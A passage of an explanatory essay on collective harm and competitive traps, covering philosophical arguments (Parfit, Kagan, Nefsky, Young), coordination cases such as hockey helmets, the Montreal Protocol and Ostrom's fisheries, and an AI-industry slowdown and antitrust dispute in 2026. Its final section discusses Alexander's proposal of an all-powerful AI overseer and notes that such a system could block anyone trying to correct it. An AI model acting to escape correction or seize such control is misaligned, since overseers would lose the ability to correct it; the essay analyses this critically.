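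The philosopher Jonathan Glover told this story in a 1975 paper (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation) to defend his *principle of divisibility*. The principle holds that if a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each act has done a hundredth of it, even if nobody could notice that hundredth. Every bandit ate 100 beans each week, so by this principle he did as much harm in the second week as in the first.

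Glover made an exception for results that are all or nothing. If a candidate wins an election by 5,000 votes, one vote more or less would not have changed who won. He contrasted this with leaving a heater on during a power shortage, which might make everyone's power cut a hundredth of a second longer. Even then, he was inclined to think that leaving a heater on does no harm if only one person in the country does it. How wrong an act is can therefore depend on how many other people are doing it.

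Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

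Parfit gave two reasons why these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. If pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer adds a tiny amount to a thousand people's pain, and the total equals what he used to inflict on one person. If it can't, each torturer still knowingly belongs to a group that together inflicts great suffering. Parfit believed that pain can get worse unnoticeably, but he preferred to rely on the second reason because fewer people would dispute it.

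Many everyday cases don't need either argument. Someone who drives to work instead of taking the bus might delay a hundred other people by twenty seconds each. The delays add up to more than half an hour, which may be much longer than the driver saves. Similarly, when Steve disconnected his filter at the polluted lake, each of the other 999 farmers lost only $1 a month, but he cost them $999 in total to save himself $300.

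It is harder to say what is wrong with an act that probably has no effect. This is a particular problem for *consequentialists*, who judge acts only by their results, and Kagan (2011) tried to solve it in *Do I Make a Difference?* Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many have sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, an average of one death per purchase.

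More generally, suppose *n* people do something that brings total benefits of *g*, shared equally among the acts, and one of the acts sets off a harm of *B*. The expected value of each act is then

*g*/*n* − *B*/*n*,

which is negative whenever the total harm is greater than the total benefit. Kagan's answer is that an act can be wrong because of what it might do, just as it is wrong to fire a gun at someone when only one chamber is loaded.

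The calculation assumes that one customer is as likely as any other to set off the harm. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that this reasoning fails for real markets, where supply chains have slack. Suppose a shop sells 210 to 230 chickens a week, always orders 250, and would order fewer only if sales fell below 200. A regular customer who knows this can be almost sure that giving up chicken won't affect the order. Most customers don't know such details, but they may reasonably suspect that shops and suppliers ignore small changes.

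A different objection is that some harms have no exact tipping point. Whether a fish stock recovers may depend on the weather and other luck as well as on the size of the catch. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2021) replies that luck makes the tipping point impossible to know but doesn't remove it, because under the conditions that actually occur, there is still a catch size beyond which the stock won't recover.

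Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has pressed the objection furthest. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) adapts another of Parfit's examples. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and a cart will share whatever they pour into it among ten thousand desperately thirsty men. One pint gives each man one extra drop, which seems too little to change how thirsty he feels. Nefsky thinks there may be no chance that a particular pint makes the difference. Kagan and others answer that if no drop helps, then ten thousand drops can't help, which is absurd. Nefsky replies, as Venkatesh (2023) recounts in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, that this is an old puzzle about vague words like "heap". No single grain seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet heaps exist. She says we need to solve the puzzle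 and can't use it to prove that some particular drop matters.

Nefsky doesn't accept Parfit's appeal to the group either. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, she asks why someone whose act changes nothing should count as part of the group that does the harm. Her own solution is that people can help to bring about a result even if their act doesn't determine whether it happens. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) says many voters already think of their votes this way. She concludes that our duty is to hold back often enough, not every time, so one unnecessary drive on a sunny Sunday may be fine even though a lifetime of them is not.

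This dispute is unsettled, but it mostly concerns people whose contributions are tiny, such as shoppers, drivers and voters. A company that pollutes a river or sells a billion dollars' worth of bad loans can't claim that its actions make no noticeable difference.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Even people who do a great deal of harm can offer the excuse that someone else would do it if they didn't. In 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, defended the country's arms exports by saying that stopping them would mean "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes the remark as an example of a common form of argument.

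In philosophers' standard example, which Bernard Williams gave in 1973, a chemist named George is offered a job developing chemical weapons. He thinks nobody should do this work, but he knows another chemist will take the job if he refuses. Venkatesh points out that Kagan's argument doesn't apply here, because someone will certainly do the research, so George's refusal has no chance of preventing its large effects. If results are all that count, and the other chemist would do the same work, George does nothing wrong by accepting.

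Replacement is rarely that certain. Suppose the research would lead to 1,000 deaths, and there is a 95 per cent chance that an equally able chemist would take George's place. George then prevents 50 deaths on average by refusing. He prevents more if the replacement would be slower or less skilled. But if the replacement would be more eager to do the work, George might do less harm by taking the job himself.

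In markets, when one participant stops causing harm, others often replace only part of it. Where governments limit total carbon dioxide emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, a household that uses less energy may free permits for somebody else. Venkatesh thinks that cutting one's emissions by a tonne probably reduces the total, though by less than a tonne. Similarly, when a clothing maker refuses to run a sweatshop, its rivals will take over many of its orders, but customers will buy fewer clothes in total if those rivals have to charge a little more.

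The excuse has some odd implications even when replacement is certain. Glover remarks that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer, so the excuse would clear almost anyone of almost any wrong. It also depends on other people being willing to do the same wrong. Suppose ten chemists could develop the weapon, and each would refuse the job if he expected the other nine to refuse. Each expects one of the others to accept, so whoever gets the offer first takes it. Refusing would have changed nothing, but only because the other nine were relying on the same excuse.

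Glover himself judged acts by their results, and looked for an answer in results that the excuse leaves out. A chemist who refuses a job in weapons research can do something useful instead, which the person who takes the job might not have done. His refusal may make colleagues think less of such research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job but secretly works slowly to limit the harm, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover admitted that these effects won't always outweigh the salary, especially for someone with a large family and no influence.

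Some people would refuse whatever the results. Glover calls their view the *Solzhenitsyn principle*, after the Russian writer who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover worried that such people keep their hands clean while others suffer for it. In another of Williams's examples, a traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if the traveller shoots one, but all twenty will die if the traveller refuses.

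But when George refuses, he loses a salary and nobody else is worse off, whereas when the traveller refuses, nineteen people die who could have lived. The worry about clean hands applies only when taking part would protect someone. An arms exporter or an AI company would need to show that it does the work more safely than its replacement would. An AI company would also need to show that its own progress hadn't made its rivals hurry, because it can't treat their speed as inevitable if it helped cause it.

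The replacement excuse can therefore show that refusing would have done little good, but that doesn't make it acceptable to take part and keep the profits. Believing the excuse can also do harm, since people in the experiments with mice were more willing to take the money when they thought their own choice wouldn't matter.

### "I had no choice"

People who say they had no choice usually had an alternative they didn't want to take. That is still a good excuse if every alternative would have required a greater sacrifice than we could reasonably expect of them.

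Suppose two clothing factories would each have to spend another $60,000 a year to pay decent wages. The first makes a profit of $40,000 a year, so with decent wages it would lose $20,000 a year until it closed. Its workers would then lose their jobs, and a harsher factory would get its orders. Its owner has a strong excuse for paying badly. The second factory's owner doesn't have that excuse, because the factory makes $500,000 a year and would still make $440,000 if it paid decent wages.

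In Prospect's *Are markets amoral?* (2022), the philosopher Julian Baggini argues that markets are neither good nor evil in themselves, and that the good and the bad come from the people who trade in them. He thinks markets rarely have to force people to put money first, because most do so freely. That describes the second owner fairly well, but not the first. Baggini also accepts that bad rules can let careless farmers undercut careful ones, which limits how much the careful ones can do.

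It can be hard to tell whether a company really has little money to spare. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whom Venkatesh quotes, wrote that each firm in the clothing industry's supply chain "believes itself to be operating close to the margin", but a firm can be wrong about this. A small workshop with one customer probably is close to the margin, while the famous brand at the other end of the chain may have plenty to spare.

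The threat of ruin doesn't excuse everything. It might excuse an owner for paying low wages, but not for locking the fire exits to prevent theft, because workers could die. The excuse also depends on who faces ruin. If a company fails, its chief executive can usually find another job, while an employee in a town with one large employer may not. A company that can no longer afford to be careful because it borrowed so heavily is partly responsible for its lack of choice.

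Someone who can't stop doing harm may still be able to reduce it. The owner of the struggling factory could tell her customers what she pays her workers, and support a minimum wage that her rivals would also have to pay. Neither step would close the factory, so she can't excuse refusing to take them by saying she has no choice.

### Too many hands

Sometimes an organisation has clearly done wrong, but it is hard to say which of its members did. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it.

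Blame can also be hard to assign within a company. Suppose an engineer reports that a new car's brakes sometimes fail in cold weather. Her manager shortens the report, a lawyer softens the wording, and a director who has seen only a one-page summary approves the car for sale. Several people die that winter when their brakes fail, and each of the four can blame the other three.

Thompson rejected two simple solutions. One is to blame whoever is in charge, but the director may not have known about the danger. The other is to blame everyone in the organisation equally, which would treat the engineer who gave the warning like the lawyer who weakened it. Thompson wanted to judge people individually, by what they contributed and by whether ignorance or pressure excused them. On this view, the lawyer is seriously at fault if he understood the report, and the director is at fault if she arranged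 things so that bad news wouldn't reach her.

Judging individuals works best when somebody has at least been careless, and it helps less when the harm comes from thousands of people who each behaved acceptably.

### Responsibility without blame

Young considered such a case in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death. Sandy, a single mother of two, has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She can't find a flat she can afford near her job, so she spends her savings on a car and looks further away. She finds one, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, and she no longer has the money. She and her children now face homelessness, although the people she has dealt with have obeyed the law and mostly treated her decently.

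Young thought that we need two ideas of responsibility to deal with both kinds of case.

| | Liability | Shared responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Who did this, and were they at fault? | Who takes part in the arrangements that keep causing it? |
| Who is responsible | Particular culprits, which usually clears everyone else | Everyone who takes part, sometimes including the victims |
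| Where it looks | Mainly to the past | Mainly to the future |
| What people owe | Punishment or compensation | Working with others to change the arrangements |

She also applied the second idea to sweatshops. A factory manager who beats workers or breaks safety laws is liable in the ordinary way. Someone who buys a cheap shirt takes part in the trade that makes such factories profitable, and so shares the responsibility for changing it, but isn't to blame for the beatings.

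Young thought some people had to do more than others. She suggested considering how much power people have over the process, how much they gain from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that could act together. A multinational brand has power over its suppliers, and a well-off shopper benefits from low prices. The workers have the strongest interest in reform, so Young thought they shared the responsibility even though they were the victims.

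The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote an admiring foreword to the book, but she objected that Young lets individuals off too lightly. Suppose a shopper learned ten years ago how a company treats its workers and could easily have joined a campaign, but never did. In Young's account, she had a responsibility to act then and still has one now, but it always concerns the future. She can therefore do nothing for the rest of her life without becoming guilty of anything. Nussbaum argued that we can blame someone for failing to do what she ought to have done.

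Young accepted that people who do nothing deserve criticism, though not blame or guilt. She feared that people who feel accused will defend themselves and blame others when they need to cooperate. That is a good reason for campaigners to be careful with blame, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves any. Nussbaum is right that a shopper who knew about the harm for ten years and could easily have helped deserves blame. Her view also fits well with Nefsky's, because a person can eventually fail in a duty to do enough over time.

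### People who keep the trap in place

Most of these excuses apply to ordinary participants, who didn't choose the rewards they face. People who write the rules, such as the officials who set Atlanta's test targets, can't blame the rules in the same way, though they may face pressures of their own, such as the next election.

Companies that lobby against better rules also lose part of their excuse. A firm that cuts corners because its rivals do may be under real pressure, but if it pays to defeat a law that would bind them all, it helps keep that pressure in place. Suppose one of the fish farmers also sells bottled water to the village downstream. Every other farmer would gain from a law requiring filters, but he earns more while the lake is dirty, so he campaigns against it. He didn't create the trap, and his own farm causes only a thousandth of the pollution, but if his campaign succeeds,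 he shares the blame for all of the pollution. Card's definition covers him because it includes people who culpably maintain a harm as well as those who inflict it.

Profit alone doesn't prove guilt. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle has done nothing wrong, but should still give it back. In the same way, shareholders who made money from a harmful practice without knowing about it may owe something towards repairing the damage, even if they deserve no punishment.

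People who hide what they know have less of an excuse. They can't say that everyone accepted the practice, because they kept some people from objecting. The bankers who concealed bad loans gave investors no chance to refuse them. Concealment also makes the trap harder to fix, since voters and regulators are unlikely to change rewards whose effects they can't see. This is one reason Ludlow cared so much about leaks.

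All these people benefit when others conclude that nobody is to blame. If a thousand people contributed to a harm and one of them blocked the law that would have prevented it, talk of "the system" makes him look no more responsible than the rest. He may even encourage such talk, because it sounds thoughtful and does him no harm.

Looking for villains can go wrong in the opposite way. Suppose a bank pays its 100 loan officers a bonus for every loan, whether or not the borrower can repay it, and each year about one officer in ten starts to falsify applications. If the bank dismisses those ten but keeps the bonus, it can expect to dismiss about ten more next year. Putting the ten on trial may also satisfy the public, so that nobody asks who designed the bonus. But if the bank changes the bonus without dismissing the ten, the borrowers and investors they cheated get no justice, and the other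 ninety officers learn that lying carried no penalty.

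## What has stopped competitors from harming everyone?

Punishing culprits does little to stop the harm that competition causes if the rewards stay the same. Stopping it usually requires changing what competitors gain or lose by their actions, what they can expect of one another, or what the winner gets.

### A rule for the whole league

In 1969 an opponent hit Ted Green, an ice-hockey player for the Boston Bruins, on the head with a stick and badly injured him. Few professionals wore helmets then. Schelling opens *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with what players told Newsweek soon afterwards. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't because the others didn't. If the league required helmets, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind".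 Green's teammate Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but according to Schelling he didn't.

According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players who vote in secret almost always favour a helmet rule. The secret ballot protects them from ridicule, and the rule removes the disadvantage of wearing a helmet because their opponents have to wear one too. In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players, and the last veteran to play without one retired in 1997. Harvard's professors voted for a cap on A's for much the same reason that players favour a helmet rule.

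Hockey is an easy case because referees can see every player's head, the league decides who may play, and a helmet costs little. Competitors are harder to limit when nobody has authority over all of them.

### How many have to join?

Schelling asked how many people must show restraint before they gain from it, even if everyone else carries on as before. On the lake with a thousand fish farms, the answer is 301. Each month, a filter costs its owner $300 and saves every farm $1. If 301 farms filter, each of them earns $1 a month, compared with nothing when nobody filters. The other 699 farms earn $301 each.

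Suppose the 301 farmers sign a pact that lapses if anyone leaves. Nobody will leave, because the lake would then become as dirty as before. But if 600 farmers sign a pact that lapses only when fewer than 301 remain, each can gain $299 by leaving while the others continue. The pact will tend to shrink to 301 members. All the farmers on the lake then earn a total of about $211,000 a month, far less than the $700,000 they would earn if everyone filtered.

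The success of an agreement sometimes depends more on how many stay out than on how many join. In Schelling's example, whalers who limit their catch achieve nothing if enough other ships hunt without limit. But if the whalers want a lighthouse, they need only enough members to share the cost, and outsiders can't spoil it. Joint research on AI safety is like the lighthouse in this respect. A pause in developing dangerous AI is more like the limit on whaling, because one company outside the agreement might cause a disaster.

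### A treaty that made staying out expensive

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer. A country that gave up CFCs on its own would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with the world. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, and the world has stopped making about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers.

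The treaty took effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. It also barred members from trading CFCs with non-members. To see how such a ban works, suppose each fish farmer also earns $1 a month by trading with each of the others, and farmers who sign the pact trade only with one another. When 400 have signed, an outsider who joins gains $400 in trade with them but loses $599 in trade with the other outsiders. When 650 have signed, an outsider who joins gains $650 and loses $349. The net gain of $301 is slightly more than the $299 a farmer saves by not filtering. The ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which it pays to join once enough others have.

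Richer countries also set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so DuPont needed a rule that also bound its rivals.

The problem was also easier to solve than most. The American government estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in long-run benefits, at a cost of about $21 billion, even if no other country did the same. The United States, the largest consumer, was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty is good evidence that trade measures can sustain an agreement, but it doesn't show that they would be enough where restraint is expensive and there are no good substitutes.

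It also shows how hard it is to catch cheats. Schelling points out that enforcement usually depends on whether people can observe each actor's choices or only the total. Scientists get the total by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. After 2012, emissions of one banned CFC rose when they should have been falling, and researchers took several years to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

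### Fishermen who policed themselves

Competitors can sometimes make and enforce a rule without a government. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishermen in Alanya, on Turkey's south coast, were fighting over the best places to set their nets. Over roughly ten years, they worked out a way to share them. Each September they listed everyone entitled to fish and every usable site, spaced so that one net didn't block the fish from the next. They drew lots for their starting sites. Each boat then moved one site east every day from September to January, and one site west every day from January to May, so everyone got a turn at the best sites.

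The fishermen didn't need inspectors to enforce their turns. A cheat would want one of the best sites, and the fisherman whose turn it was would certainly be there that morning. The others had reason to support him because their own turns were coming.

Ostrom found that arrangements that lasted usually had these features:

- clear limits on who could use the resource;
- rules that suited local conditions;
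- a say for users in changing the rules;
- monitors who were users themselves or answered to them;
- mild penalties for a first offence and harsher ones for repeated offences;
- cheap ways to settle disputes;
- a government that let users organise themselves;
- for large systems, local groups within wider ones.

Bodrum, further along the Turkish coast, lacked most of them. It had about 400 fishermen. Larger trawlers competed with small boats, charter boats and divers, and each group wanted different things. Officials didn't enforce the rule that kept trawlers away from the shore. The users never agreed on limits, and newcomers kept arriving until there was little profit left.

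Ostrom's cases show that a commons can escape ruin even if nobody owns it and no government runs it. But most involved neighbours who expected to deal with one another for life. Even Alanya's success was partial, because its rules shared out the fishing sites but didn't limit the total catch. Ostrom classed the arrangement as fragile, partly because it had no firm limit on who could join.

### When promises hold

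Awrey's promise to wear a helmet failed because nobody penalized him for breaking it, even though everyone could see that he had. A promise among competitors is more likely to last if each can respond when another cheats.

The two petrol stations each make $500 a day if both charge high prices. A station that cuts its price makes $700 a day until its rival notices, and then both make $300. It gains $200 a day until the rival notices and loses $200 a day afterwards. If the stations will compete for another 100 days, cutting the price pays only if the rival takes more than 50 days to notice. On the last day it always pays, because the rival has no time left to respond.

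Promises therefore hold best among a few competitors who can see what the others do and will deal with one another for a long time. With a thousand farms, the others wouldn't let the lake get filthy again just to punish Steve. Hidden cheating can go on for years. After the Second World War, Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 more whales than the country reported to an international commission. If one company could win the AI race for good, its rivals would have no later chance to punish it.

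*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei compares a limit on the speed of AI development to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Those treaties had only a few parties, and satellites could count missile silos. Satellites can't detect a company's improvements to its software, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. The White House Accord also has few signatories, and they meet regularly, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

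A promise also needs clear conditions for when it applies. OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) points out that the charter doesn't define such a project or specify how close to AGI it must be. The charter suggests only that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could therefore keep competing without clearly breaking its promise.

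### Making companies pay for the harm

If Steve had to compensate the other farmers for the $999 of damage he causes them each month, he would pay $300 for a filter. *Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm, can end a trap this way without anyone having to trust anyone else.

It can also work in the example of two AI companies, where each company gains 25 on average by joining a rival that is already racing, however bad the disaster would be. Suppose any company that raced must pay an extra 60 after a disaster. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent, so racing now costs 30 more on average, which outweighs the gain of 25, and a company does better to hold back even if its rival races. The extra payment changes the company's choice because holding back avoids the payment, though not the company's share of the disaster.

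A lawsuit can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $20 billion can spend $300 million to remove a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The precaution prevents $1 billion of damage on average, so it is well worth taking. But the company can lose at most $20 billion, and a 1 per cent chance of that costs it $200 million on average, so skipping the precaution is cheaper for the company. If the disaster would destroy the company or the courts anyway, the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no extra reason to prevent it.

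A government could require companies to insure against such damage. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect companies and charge reckless ones more, though an insurer can go bankrupt too. Fines for near misses or skipped precautions partly avoid the problem of bankruptcy because the company pays while it still has money. But fining near misses requires a regulator who can recognise them.

### Changing what the winner gets

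By the early 1990s, much of Alaska's halibut fishery was open for only two or three days a year. The government limited the total catch, which protected the halibut, but it closed the season when boats reached the limit, so each crew fished as fast as it could, even in dangerous weather. In 1995 the government kept the limit but gave each boat owner a fixed share of the catch. Owners no longer had to race, because a faster rival couldn't take their share, and the season grew to about eight months.

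Companies racing to build AI could agree to share the prize. In the two-company example with a disaster cost of 80, a company that races alone gains 10 on average. If it must give half of any prize to its rival, it loses 15 on average, so neither has a reason to start. If one races anyway, the other gains nothing by joining, because it gets half the prize either way. The windfall clause mentioned earlier uses a similar idea, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits.

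Sharing the prize doesn't protect outsiders, though. If a disaster would cost each company only 40, racing is still profitable after the split, however much a disaster might harm everyone else. The agreement also depends on the winner paying the others, and a company that controlled the most powerful technology in the world might be hard to sue. Companies that share their profits have less reason to improve their products, too. In Alaska, the established owners received their shares for free while newcomers had to buy them, and many crew members lost their jobs as owners combined shares on fewer boats.

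### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

When rivals agree to compete less, they may protect the public or, like petrol stations that form a cartel, exploit it. American competition (antitrust) law exists largely to stop cartels, and it could also stop AI companies from agreeing to slow down.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts judge most agreements by a *rule of reason*, which means weighing the good they do for competition against the harm. But agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without that weighing. A promise by rivals not to develop better models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

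An agreement between competitors to limit competition may be illegal even if it is meant to prevent harm. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because antitrust law doesn't allow competitors to justify such a rule by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

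Felstead applies the law to four ways of pausing AI development that Alaga and Schuett set out in 2023. In each, companies stop work on a model and others like it after tests reveal a dangerous ability.

| How the pause comes about | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, and a court might find it illegal *per se* |
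| Each company separately promises a shared auditor to pause when any company's model fails | Some, though the auditor's independence could help the companies argue for the rule of reason |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

Companies can therefore pause alone, which may achieve little, but they risk violating antitrust law if they promise one another that they will all pause. A government can remove this problem by imposing the limit itself.

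### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that a joint slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to companies agreeing privately to hold back together, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

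The plaintiffs have no leaked documents. They claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In this account, Amodei's essay of 12 September was the proposal. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin the work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for weeks.

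The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to proceed as proof of intent. But rivals can agree in public that AI should advance more slowly without agreeing to slow down, and they can work together on safety tests without limiting anyone's output. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the companies made a commitment. The suit is better evidence that discussing restraint is risky for rivals than that these companies made a pact.

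### Waiver, guidance or neither?

Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Others were hostile, including Josh Hawley, a Republican, who said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about agreements to slow the release of new AI abilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the government. Several suggested that the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission could review a proposed agreement and say whether it would object. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another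 preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the leading developers had shown that their own incentives wouldn't keep AI safe. The Chamber, a business group, quoted only a handful of unnamed experts, so their informed opinions may not represent the profession as a whole.

Companies currently have little guidance on collaborating with competitors. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) says that the government withdrew its long-standing guidelines at the end of the Biden administration, and that the two agencies asked for comments on possible new ones in February 2026. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have several legal ways to work together on safety. That is probably true of sharing test methods or accident reports, but a joint limit on speed is much riskier.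 New guidance can't remove all the risk because private citizens can sue even if the government chooses not to.

The experts' preference for guidance makes sense for safety research. For a slowdown, a law that sets the limit would give companies more certainty and leave the decision to elected officials. So antitrust law can explain why AI companies haven't signed a pact, but it is not a good reason for them to oppose such a law.

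### Rules that protect the companies that write them

Many critics suspect that the companies want an exemption to protect themselves. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had sought a broad exemption, and that the Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption. The scope matters because a waiver to discuss dangerous abilities gives companies much less room for abuse than one that lets them agree on release dates.

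Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. But a company trapped by competition might well ask for both, since either could produce a limit that binds its rivals. If it wants safety, it should accept three conditions that a company seeking a cartel would resist: outside members on the body that sets the standards, publication of the body's decisions, and an end date for the exemption.

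Even sincere companies may write rules that suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would decide how fast the technology should advance. Gomez has an interest too, because his company would have to live with limits it hadn't helped to set, but so would most people in the world.

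### One overseer for everyone

Alexander proposes a much greater concentration of power. In *Meditations on Moloch*, he argues that only a power strong enough to restrain every competitor can protect what people value from competition. He compares this power to a gardener. A well-run community or country isn't enough, because less scrupulous rivals can eventually overtake it. He expects people to build an AI far more capable than themselves, and hopes they can give it human values and let it limit competition.

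He reasons that a multipolar trap needs several competitors who can't bind one another, so a single power that can bind them all would remove it. Such a power would solve the whaling problem because nobody would be outside the agreement.

But people disagree about what good values are, and whoever builds the overseer would have to choose. A small mistake could become permanent, because an overseer strong enough to stop every rival could also stop anyone who tried to correct it. Competition does harm, but it also lets people leave a bad employer or copy a better country. The proposal could even make the race worse. If the first powerful AI will govern everyone, each company has a reason to make sure its own AI comes first, and to trust its own values more than its rivals'.

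Alexander answers that the alternative may be worse. He thinks that if nobody is in charge, competition, which has no values, will eventually determine the future. His argument is strong if competition really will destroy everything else, which Mowshowitz and others dispute, but weaker if narrower authorities can deal with the worst traps one at a time. The hockey league needed power only over helmets, and the Montreal Protocol left countries free to compete in almost everything except ozone-depleting chemicals. A narrow authority over advanced AI would still need to cover every country able to build it, and so far none does.
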